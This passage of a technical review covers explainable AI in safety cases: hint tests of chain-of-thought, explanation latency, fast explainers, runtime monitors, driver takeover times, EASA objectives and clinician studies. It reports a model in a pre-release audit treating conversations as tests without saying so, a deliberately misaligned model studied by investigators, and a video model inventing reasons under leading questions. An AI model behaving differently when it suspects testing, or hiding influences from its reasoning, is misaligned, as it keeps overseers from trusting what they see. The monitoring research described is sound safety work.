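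Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests can mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A short text cannot mention everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out the hint may mean only that the reasoning is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. Giving the models more computation also raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

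This is a good defence of the reasoning as a partial description, but it does not help a safety engineer much. If the hint is the fault, reasoning that leaves it out has failed to reveal the fault, whatever the reason for the omission. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sensibly propose to keep using written reasoning for monitoring, but not to treat it as an adequate explanation without further checks.

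### Explanations from a company that wants approval

All these experiments assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be informative. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, in which everybody wants to find the faults, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Their main example of the latter is a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who may sue. In an adversarial setting, the provider can make explanations misleading.

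A safety case involves both settings. When SMIRK's developers look for faults in their own detector, they gain nothing by fooling themselves. Once they submit the heat maps to a certifier, they want approval, so the certifier has to consider how a faulty detector might have produced the same heat maps. Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking the explanations would solve this. At best, an examiner can confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision it describes, and an examiner with enough access to do more would usually learn more by testing the decisions themselves. The pedestrian detector's certifier should therefore ask to run it on images of their own choosing before asking for heat maps.

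## Computing an explanation before a deadline

Speed matters when a person or a program has to act on an explanation while the system is running. For example, a pilot may use the explanation to decide whether to follow a recommendation. A runtime monitor, which watches the system and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong, may also use it. A certifier or a developer looking for faults can wait overnight for a heat map. An accident investigator can wait for weeks, as long as the car stored the image and the manufacturer kept the version of the network that the car was running.

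Even in operation, a system can make most decisions before anyone computes an explanation. SMIRK could brake and store the image, and an engineer could compute the heat map the next day. An explanation has a deadline only if it can change what the system or its operator does next.

### Soft and hard deadlines

*Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Pan and Mishra, 2023) distinguishes soft real-time systems, where lateness lowers the quality of the service, from hard ones, where a missed deadline can be catastrophic. A video game that draws a frame late looks worse for a moment, while an emergency brake that acts late may kill somebody. An explanation has a soft deadline if it is shown on a passenger's screen, and a hard one if a monitor needs it before the monitor can stop the car.

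Average latency cannot show that a system meets a hard deadline. Suppose the limit is 100 ms, 99 explanations take 50 ms each, and the hundredth takes 1,050 ms. The average is only 60 ms, but the last explanation is 950 ms late. To show that a system meets a hard deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest the computation can take on the given hardware. They estimate it by analysing the program together with the processor, or by timing the program under deliberately bad conditions and adding a margin. A graphics processor makes both methods harder, because it may be busy with another job, wait for shared memory, or slow down when hot.

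Developers need to time many runs to show that late explanations are rare. If 100 runs all meet the deadline, the $3/n$ rule used for clean heat maps gives 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 3 percent of runs are late. At ten runs a second, that could still mean a late explanation about every three seconds. To rule out more than one an hour with the same confidence, the developers would need about 108,000 runs without a miss, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

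Running time is easier to bound for some explainers than for others. A gradient map requires the same calculations for every image of a given size, whereas a counterfactual explainer such as DiCE runs a search whose length depends on the input. Developers would have to cut that search off at the deadline and decide what the system should do if it has no explanation by then.

### Counting the model runs

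Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, a paper on mobile networks, divide the total delay into three parts:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{xai}} + T_{\text{comm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{inf}}$ is the time the model takes to produce its output (inference), $T_{\text{xai}}$ is the time the explainer takes, and $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the time taken to pass data between components. $T_{\text{xai}}$ is often the largest of the three, because many explainers run the model many times.

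Consider a car that travels at 50 km/h and makes a new decision every 100 ms. Its network needs 10 ms for a forward pass, which computes the output, and 30 ms for a forward and a backward pass, which also give the gradients. These are round numbers for illustration. If the explainer does its runs one after another, the times are as follows:

| Explainer | Model runs | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
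| Gradient map | 1 forward and backward | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| LIME or sampled Shapley values, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 forward | 10 s | 139 m |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 features | 1,048,576 forward | 2.9 hours | 146 km |

Only the gradient map fits into the cycle. Together with the original detection, it takes 40 ms, which leaves 60 ms for communication and for using the map. SMIRK starts to examine an object when a collision is less than four seconds away, which at this speed means within 56 metres. The car would cover more than a third of that distance while integrated gradients were being computed. The explanation from 1,000 altered copies would be ready six seconds after the collision.

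Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute even for 20 features, which is very few for an image. A 14-by-14 grid of patches has 196 features and would require about $10^{59}$ runs.

Batching shortens these times considerably. A graphics processor can handle many altered copies at once, because no copy depends on the result for another. It can also batch the steps in integrated gradients, because every point between the baseline and the image is known in advance. Basaran and Dressler timed a SHAP explanation with 16 samples at about 15 ms on their system, where 16 model runs of 5.2 ms each would take 83 ms in sequence. Once the processor is full, larger batches bring no further speedup. Even a processor that ran 1,000 copies in the time of one would need more than 10 seconds to compute the exact Shapley values of 20 features.

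Developers can also batch several camera frames. This raises the number of explanations per second, but the first frame has to wait for the last, so each explanation may arrive later.

Explainers that use random samples also have to trade time for accuracy. The typical error of an average over $m$ independent samples is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the individual samples. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many samples. If 1,000 runs leave an error of 0.02 in a feature's score, an error of 0.01 takes 4,000 runs, or 40 seconds in the car without batching.

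A better choice of samples can reduce $\sigma$. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) paired each random group of features with the group of all remaining features. With this pairing, the sampling method KernelSHAP needed 250 to 1,000 runs instead of 1,200 to 2,000 to reach a given accuracy on three tabular datasets. Even the reduced number of runs would take far too long for the car if they happened in sequence.

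### Training a network to explain the network

FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues' method, does most of its computation before anyone uses the system. It trains a second network to produce all the Shapley values for an image in a single forward pass.

Each training step picks an image, a class and a random group $S$ of patches. It then measures how much the classifier's output changes when only those patches are visible, compared with none, and adjusts the explainer so that its scores for the patches add up more closely to that change. The quantity to minimise is the average of

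$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

where $v(S)$ is the output with only the patches in $S$ visible, $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with none, and $\phi_i$ is the explainer's score for patch $i$. This is close to the infidelity measure, which also compares a predicted change with the real one. The developers never have to supply correct Shapley values, which they could not compute for images anyway. Jethani and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained explainer would output exact Shapley values, provided that enough data are available and the scores have to add up to the right total.

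They timed several methods on 1,000 images, using one data-centre graphics processor. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The deletion score is the average accuracy as a tester removes the patches that the explanation ranks highest, and the insertion score is the average accuracy as the tester adds them.

| Method | Average time per image | Deletion score (low is good) | Insertion score (high is good) |
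|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 ms | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 55 ms | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP | 27 s | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP, same treatment of missing patches as FastSHAP | 28 s | 0.54 | 0.86 |

FastSHAP was more than 10,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP, but its loss of accuracy is harder to measure. FastSHAP and the last method in the table estimate the same Shapley values, yet one has the better deletion score and the other has the better insertion score. At least one of them must therefore be noticeably inaccurate, and nobody can compute the true values to find out which.

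On tables with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues could run KernelSHAP until its values settled and use those values as the reference for measuring accuracy. KernelSHAP needed at least 600 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy. But KernelSHAP becomes more accurate the longer it runs, while the accuracy of a trained explainer like FastSHAP is fixed after training.

*CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses correct explanations for training but needs fewer of them. It first makes many masked copies of an input and picks the one that changes the model's output least, because similar outputs suggest similar explanations. It then trains a network to represent the input and this copy alike and other inputs differently. Finally, it trains a small final part on Shapley values for only 5 to 25 percent of the training inputs. On census data, its accuracy was competitive with that of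 sampling methods that ran the model 512 and 1,024 times per explanation. On CIFAR-10, its deletion score was 0.37, against 0.42 for FastSHAP, and the insertion scores were about the same.

Chuang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of an explanation, which would be very useful in a safety case if it were tight. One of the terms in the limit is

$$\sqrt{M}\,K\,\lVert x \rVert$$

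where $M$ is the number of features, $K$ limits how steep the model can be anywhere, and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the input vector. Training the explainer does not reduce this term. If the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, every true score lies between $-1$ and 1, so an explainer that always output zeros would have an error of at most $\sqrt{M}$. As soon as $K\lVert x \rVert$ exceeds 1, the proven limit is weaker than that. Image networks can easily exceed it, because small changes to many pixels can change their output a great deal.

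### A second network in the safety case

With a trained explainer, the safety case has to cover a second network. The developers need evidence that the explainer's scores are accurate throughout the operational design domain, and they have to retrain and retest the explainer whenever they change the detector. FastSHAP normally also uses a third network, which learns to imitate the classifier on images with missing patches. The explainer learns from this third network's outputs, so errors in them can carry over into the explanations.

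The explainer and the classifier may also share weaknesses. In the image experiments by Jethani and colleagues, both started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same collection of images. Networks trained this way could both fail on the same unusual pedestrian.

A more serious problem is that FastSHAP computes its scores for a new image without running the detector, so its explanations wouldn't reveal that the faulty detector misses pedestrians with bicycles. No training image contains a bicycle, so the sound detector and the faulty one give identical outputs for all of them, and the same training procedure would produce the same explainer for both. Given an image with a bicycle, that explainer would produce the same explanation for both detectors, though only one finds the pedestrian. KernelSHAP is slow, but it would run the faulty detector with the bicycle visible and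 with it hidden, and its scores would reflect the jump in confidence.

In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe how an explainer trained on users' reactions can learn to give the explanations users prefer instead of the true ones. In their example, a faulty car stops whenever it rains, but users prefer to hear that it stopped for a red light, so the explainer learns to report a red light. FastSHAP learns from the classifier's outputs, so its training does not reward this, but the advice to test such explainers rigorously before trusting them also applies to it.

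Fast explainers may be more useful during development than in a moving car. On larger photographs, KernelSHAP took about 65 seconds per image. At that rate, explaining all 208,884 images in SMIRK's verification set would take about 158 days. FastSHAP would need roughly ten minutes, plus a few hours of training. Developers could use FastSHAP to pick out suspicious images, then check those with a slower method or by altering them. An error in a fast explanation would waste some of their time or cause them to miss a fault, but the safety case would not depend on that explanation.

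### Preparing explanations in advance

*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) describes POEM, a method that stores explanations before anyone needs them. POEM uses a slow explainer to prepare up to 5,000 sample images. A compression network reduces each sample to four or eight numbers. The slow explainer varies these numbers, turns the results back into images, gets the classifier's label for each, and fits a small decision tree to the labels.

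In operation, POEM compresses the new image and looks for the nearest stored sample that meets three conditions. The classifier must put both images in the same class, the new image must lie within the range of variations around the sample, and the sample's decision tree must send both images down the same branch. POEM then uses this tree to generate a heat map and example images, some that the classifier puts in the same class and some that it puts in another. If no sample qualifies, the slow explainer computes a new explanation.

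POEM is much faster but still slow, even on images of only 28 by 28 pixels. For a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, it found a suitable sample 95.8 percent of the time and took 15 seconds on average, compared with 230 for the slow explainer. For handwritten letters, it found one only 72.2 percent of the time and took 51 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 64 seconds.

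The average for letters also appears to leave out most of the time spent on failed searches. More than a quarter of the letters had no suitable sample, and the slow explainer took 299 seconds on average. Running it on those letters would by itself add 83 seconds to the overall average, more than the reported 51. If 51 seconds is the average for successful searches, the overall average is about two minutes. A hard deadline would have to allow for the slow explainer's longest run.

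The safety case also needs an argument that an explanation prepared for one image is faithful for another. The three conditions make this more plausible, but they do not rule out a spurious feature that appears only in the new image. Unusual images are also the least likely to have a suitable sample. Russo and colleagues suggest treating frequent failed searches as a sign that the data have changed and the model needs retraining. The system can do this without running the slow explainer.

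### Special chips and fewer steps

Pan and Mishra rewrote three kinds of explainer as matrix calculations and ran them on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. For ten inputs to an image classifier, integrated gradients took 443 seconds on an ordinary processor, 17.2 seconds on a graphics processor and 4.5 seconds on TPUs. For a malware detector, the corresponding times were 17.3, 1.6 and 0.8 seconds. On TPUs, Shapley values took 18.3 seconds for the image classifier and 3.8 seconds for the malware detector.

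Pan and Mishra call this real-time, but only the fastest of these results, an average of 80 ms per input, would fit into the car's cycle. The software may matter as much as the chip. Jethani and colleagues needed only 55 ms per image to compute integrated gradients on a single graphics processor, though with a different network and settings.

The third explainer replaces the network with one linear operation, a convolution. It sets each feature to zero in turn and scores the feature by how much the convolution's output changes. Because the convolution is linear, it can't reproduce even the toy detector that fires only when it finds both a head and legs. TPUs also gain speed by rounding numbers to 8-bit integers. If the detector in the car uses higher precision, its developers have to show that the rounded version they explain behaves the same way.

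Basaran and Dressler come closest to a working system with a deadline. Their model predicts the download speed of a phone on a moving robot from recent measurements of the radio connection. Controllers in such networks typically make decisions every 10 to 100 ms. The model and its explainer share a graphics processor with the network's signal processing. The table gives the average total delay over 100 runs:

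| Explanation | Average total delay |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 ms |
| Attention only | 5.9 ms |
| Attention and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP, 16 samples | about 20 ms (timed outside the live system) |

Attention here means the weights that the model gives to earlier moments in the data, so reading them out takes little computation. Integrated gradients are fast because Basaran and Dressler use only five steps, which can reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the correct score at $x = 2$ is 1. With five steps, the gradient is 1 at $x$ = 0.4 and 0.8 and 0 at $x$ = 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which gives a score of 0.8. A program can detect this error with little computation by comparing the sum of the scores with the real change in output, but errors in several features can cancel out.

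Basaran and Dressler found that combining attention with integrated gradients gave the most faithful explanations, but their results conflict on which method comes second. They measure faithfulness by how well a simple linear model built from the explanation predicts the network's outputs for similar inputs, where 1 is a perfect fit. In one passage, they report a score below 0.4 for attention and between 0.4 and 0.7 for SHAP. In a direct comparison, the combination scores 0.41 higher than SHAP but only 0.17 higher than attention, which would put attention ahead of SHAP. An engineer choosing a backup explainer that needs little computation could not rely on either ranking.

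The timing evidence is weak for a safety case. An average of 8.1 ms leaves less than 2 ms before a 10 ms deadline, and the paper doesn't report a worst-case time. The explainer also raised the use of the shared processor from about 63 to 73 percent. If a car's explainer shared a processor with its pedestrian detector, the developers would have to show that it could never delay the detector. They could give the detector priority, which would make explanations late whenever the detector was busy, or they could put the explainer on a separate chip.

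### Explanations that a program reads

A person also needs time to read an explanation and react, but a monitoring program can use a heat map within milliseconds. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, lists monitoring as one of five ways explainable AI can contribute to safety.

An early example, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict the errors of a steering network. A predicted steering error above five degrees counted as unsafe, and the system would then alert the driver to take over. The second network predicted errors better from the steering network's heat maps than from the camera images.

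The second network needs examples of errors to learn this. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) does not need such examples because it looks for unusual heat maps, which it calls attention maps. It computes a map for each camera image and turns it into a score, for example by averaging the map's pixels or by compressing the map and trying to rebuild it, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does with the contents of a box. A score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. Stocco and colleagues tested this in a simulator with bad weather, bad lighting and deliberately damaged driving networks. ThirdEye predicted 98 percent of the failures, up to three seconds in advance, and did better than a leading monitor that did not use explanations.

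This use makes the safety argument much simpler, because the developers can measure directly how many failures the monitor catches, how early it catches them, and how often it raises a false alarm. They don't have to decide whether the heat maps are faithful or highlight the right features. They need all three figures, since a monitor that sounded the alarm all the time would catch every failure. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm for one in a thousand, the car gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If each one triggers the brakes, this recreates SMIRK's hazard of braking for a "ghost". The developers also need to set a minimum warning time. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds, but "up to" three seconds describes the longest warning, and the developers have to plan for the shortest.

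A monitor may not need explanations. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared ThirdEye and an image-based monitor with deep ensembles, which are separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The ensembles outperformed both, caught most failures without any false alarms, and were fast enough for real-time use. In the illustrative car, running five networks in sequence would take 50 ms. Developers should therefore compare an explanation-based monitor with simpler signals before adding the extra computation.

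ThirdEye can also miss faults that a network learned in training, because it detects unusual maps. For example, if a driving network learned to rely on shadows, a map that highlights a shadow looks normal.

### Turning a language model's activations into text

Language models that act as agents have a different kind of deadline. A monitor has to finish before the agent's next action takes effect, such as running a command that deletes files. Often the system can hold the action until the check is complete, so a slow monitor makes the agent less useful but not less safe. Holding the action doesn't work if the agent controls something that cannot wait.

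Such a monitor can read the model's output and written reasoning, or examine its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction to the method of the same name, describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading words and producing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the original.

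This does not guarantee that a person will understand the description correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. It could produce wording that helps the second model rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader.

The researchers therefore tested the method on practical tasks. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test even though its output didn't mention this, and other methods supported the findings. In another test, automated investigators looked for the fault in a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without. This result is stronger evidence than the plausibility of the descriptions, because the researchers knew that the model had a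 fault.

The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it explains, and it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 100-token description therefore takes about 100 forward passes, or about one second at 10 ms each. Describing an activation for every token the agent produces would multiply the computation about a hundredfold, so a monitor would have to select a few important moments to describe.

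Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

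A safety case could include such a monitor as an additional safeguard if the argument still holds when the monitor misses something. To count it as an independent safeguard, the developers would have to show that it does not share the blind spots of the model they copied it from.

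## Whether people can use an explanation in time

A driver, pilot or doctor has to notice an explanation, understand it and decide what to do, so an explanation can meet the computer's deadline and still come too late for the person to act on it. Even with plenty of time, people may draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation.

### Better decisions, not more trust

An explanation is useful to an operator if it improves the operator's decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A study has to measure both, because a doctor can avoid under-reliance by accepting every recommendation, or over-reliance by ignoring them all.

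Trust and satisfaction are opinions about the system and its explanations. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. Even careful studies often measure only these opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated eight studies, about 16 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust. These ratings do not measure whether anybody would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

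### The time budget

An explanation can change the outcome only if the warning time is longer than everything that has to fit into it:

$$T_{\text{warning}} > T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

The warning time runs from the moment the system detects a problem to the moment of harm. The terms on the right are, in order, the times it takes for the explainer to run and for the person to notice the warning, read the explanation, decide and act.

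The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such requests. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. This includes noticing the request, deciding what to do and starting to act, but not taking in an explanation. One analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Those takeovers happened in real cars, whereas many studies use simulators, and the drivers may have been paying more attention.

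This worked example uses the set-up of a Delft University of Technology simulator experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The car is travelling at 100 km/h and is seven seconds, or 194 metres, from a crash scene when it asks the driver to take over. Stopping under hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres, so a driver who brakes has to start within about 5.3 seconds of the request. The table subtracts takeover times that Liang and colleagues collected from three experiments, which leaves the time available for computing and reading an explanation.

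| Driver | Mean takeover time | Time left for the average driver | Time left if one standard deviation slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, quiet road, visual and vibrating warning | 1.9 s | 3.4 s | 2.6 s |
| Young, no other task, quiet road | 2.6 s | 2.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Young, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.7 s | 1.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Older, reading, quiet road | 4.3 s | 0.9 s | none |

At a reading speed of roughly four words a second, the average young driver on the phone could read six words if the explanation took no time to compute. The last row may be too pessimistic, because the older drivers in it faced no urgent danger, and people tend to react faster in urgent situations. But Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the mean. Averages are therefore too optimistic, and developers have to plan for the drivers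 who take longest, just as they do for a program's worst-case execution time.

The car could speak the explanation while the driver reaches for the wheel, so the explanation need not add its full length to the total time. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested a very short message in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*. Their 45 participants watched videos of a moving car and pressed buttons to change its lane or speed. They responded after 585 milliseconds on average when the cue named the coming task, compared with 628 when it was a general warning. When participants had to do an unrelated word task in between, the advantage fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Naming the task made no significant difference to errors.

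At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about one metre in 40 milliseconds. The cue also told people what to do without explaining why, and they practised many times in a laboratory. The experiment suggests that a short instruction helps a little, but it only weakly supports showing people a heat map.

Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when the car warns drivers earlier than necessary, but get worse when the warning comes far too early. Drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. An explanation would use up part of this time, so developers would have to lengthen the buffer or accept a smaller margin for the manoeuvre.

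Some cars leave the driver no time to use an explanation. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives three to seven seconds as the usual warning time, but reports road tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. SMIRK would also leave too little time if it warned the driver instead of braking. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a driver four seconds from a collision would have to start braking within 2.8 seconds, barely more than the average takeover time.

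### What EASA expects in operation

Seven of the objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper cover the content and timing of explanations for users:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Establish how far each relevant output needs an explanation |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision is appropriate |
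| EXP-13 | Choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available, given the urgency and the user's needs |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation, or more detail, on request |

Under EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation might cover the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Two pilots may need to know, for example, that they are using the same weather information. An attribution covers only part of this list, mainly the weight of each factor.

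EASA's advice on detail under EXP-13 deals sensibly with time. An experienced user may need less detail than a novice, and anyone in an urgent situation needs a concise explanation. EASA also says that users who trust the system might accept fewer details, while those with low trust might ask for more. This advice is more doubtful, because a pilot who trusts a faulty system too much has the greatest need for information that could reveal the fault.

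EASA's approach starts before the flight, with training that teaches users how the system works so that they can later interpret its behaviour themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the flight, the system should explain any action that will affect the operation before taking it. For example, the crew should know before the system lowers the landing gear, because the aircraft will handle differently. While the system acts, it should inform users about decisions with long-term effects. Other explanations can follow the action, automatically or on request.

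EASA gives urgency as one reason for waiting until afterwards, saying that in a time-critical situation there will be "no need or benefit" for the user in getting an explanation in real time. This is in the anticipated means of compliance for EXP-15 and EXP-16, not in an objective, so an applicant could propose something else. EASA does not say how urgent a situation has to be. A natural test is to call a situation time-critical if the warning time does not cover all the terms on the right-hand side of the time budget.

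Many cockpit decisions would pass this test. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system meant to help crews organise information and compare options, with reasoning they can trace. A crew choosing between two diversion airports may have several minutes to read this reasoning. In its September 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

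### Live explanations in a self-driving car

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) are more hopeful about live explanations. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they argue that passengers and backup drivers can use these explanations to monitor a self-driving car and intervene when it makes a mistake.

Atakishiyev and colleagues take their best example from an attack on a Tesla. Security researchers at McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the car read the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev's group suggests that a display saying "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted a passenger to press an emergency stop button. The passenger would have time, because a car accelerating briskly at 2 m/s² needs about 11 seconds to get from 35 to 85 mph, and the message takes about two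 seconds to read. The message also gives the passenger something to check, since an 85 mph limit is implausible on most roads.

Whether this works elsewhere depends on the situation. Atakishiyev and colleagues use four categories from a study by Schneider and colleagues. The last column of the table below shows how the time budget applies to each.

| Category | Situation | Use of a live explanation |
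|---|---|---|
| Proactive, non-critical | No danger, and the car has time to react | The occupant can learn how the car behaves |
| Proactive, critical | A serious hazard, but the car can still act in time | The occupant may be able to intervene if the warning comes early enough |
| Reactive, non-critical | The car has to act at once, but no human life is at risk, as when an animal runs into the road | It can explain the sudden braking afterwards |
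| Reactive, critical | Too little time and a high risk to life, as when an oncoming car appears at close range | None until the danger is over |

EASA and Atakishiyev and colleagues disagree mainly about sudden danger. If an obstacle appears very close to the car, Atakishiyev and colleagues want an explanation within milliseconds, partly so that a person can take over. But delivering the explanation that quickly does not make the driver react any faster. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers with four seconds' warning reacted faster than those with seven, but took over less well. EASA's position fits these measurements better for sudden danger, though there is a good case for a live explanation of a misread speed limit.

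The case that explanations help occupants intervene still rests mostly on examples. Atakishiyev and colleagues did not test whether occupants intervene more successfully with explanations. They cite a laboratory and on-road study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations on the windscreen increased passengers' trust and sense of safety, but passengers who feel safer may also watch the road less.

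Atakishiyev and colleagues tested Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, as an explainer on six driving scenes between 4 and 12 seconds long. It answered ordinary questions about three scenes correctly, but leading questions produced false answers. Asked why a car was turning left when it was turning right, the model gave a made-up reason for the left turn. In a scene without traffic lights, it reported a red light. When a car drove through a red light, its answer was that the light had turned green.

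Atakishiyev and colleagues use these answers to describe four combinations of correct and incorrect actions and explanations. A correct explanation of a wrong action is valuable because it can expose the mistake. An incorrect explanation of a wrong action is the worst combination, because it gives a passenger who asks about the red light a reason to stay calm. Video-LLaVA also watched recordings and had no access to whatever was controlling the car, so even its correct answers describe the scene and not how the driving decision came about.

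### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Explanations can improve people's decisions on average and still make them less safe. Suppose a model's advice is right in 95 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of correct advice that doctors accept from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50 to 60 percent. Their decisions improve from 88 to about 92 percent correct, but they also accept a fifth more of the model's mistakes, and these may be the cases that kill patients. A safety case therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice.

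*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

#### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two cases without AI, then saw six with an AI model's predictions, three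 from a standard model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
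| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard model, and explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may therefore have slightly increased the loss or recovered more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, though strictly the experiment only failed to show that they did. A developer who wants to rely on explanations as a safeguard still needs better evidence.

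The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a warning, but the clinicians still did not recover from the biased advice. Lack of time was probably not the reason, because they were answering a survey and had no patient in front of them. They may not have known what a heat map over the bones meant, or may not have thought to reject the prediction because of it.

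#### Other experiments

The review of medical imaging describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, then to 88.5 percent with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heat map always came last, even a larger gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

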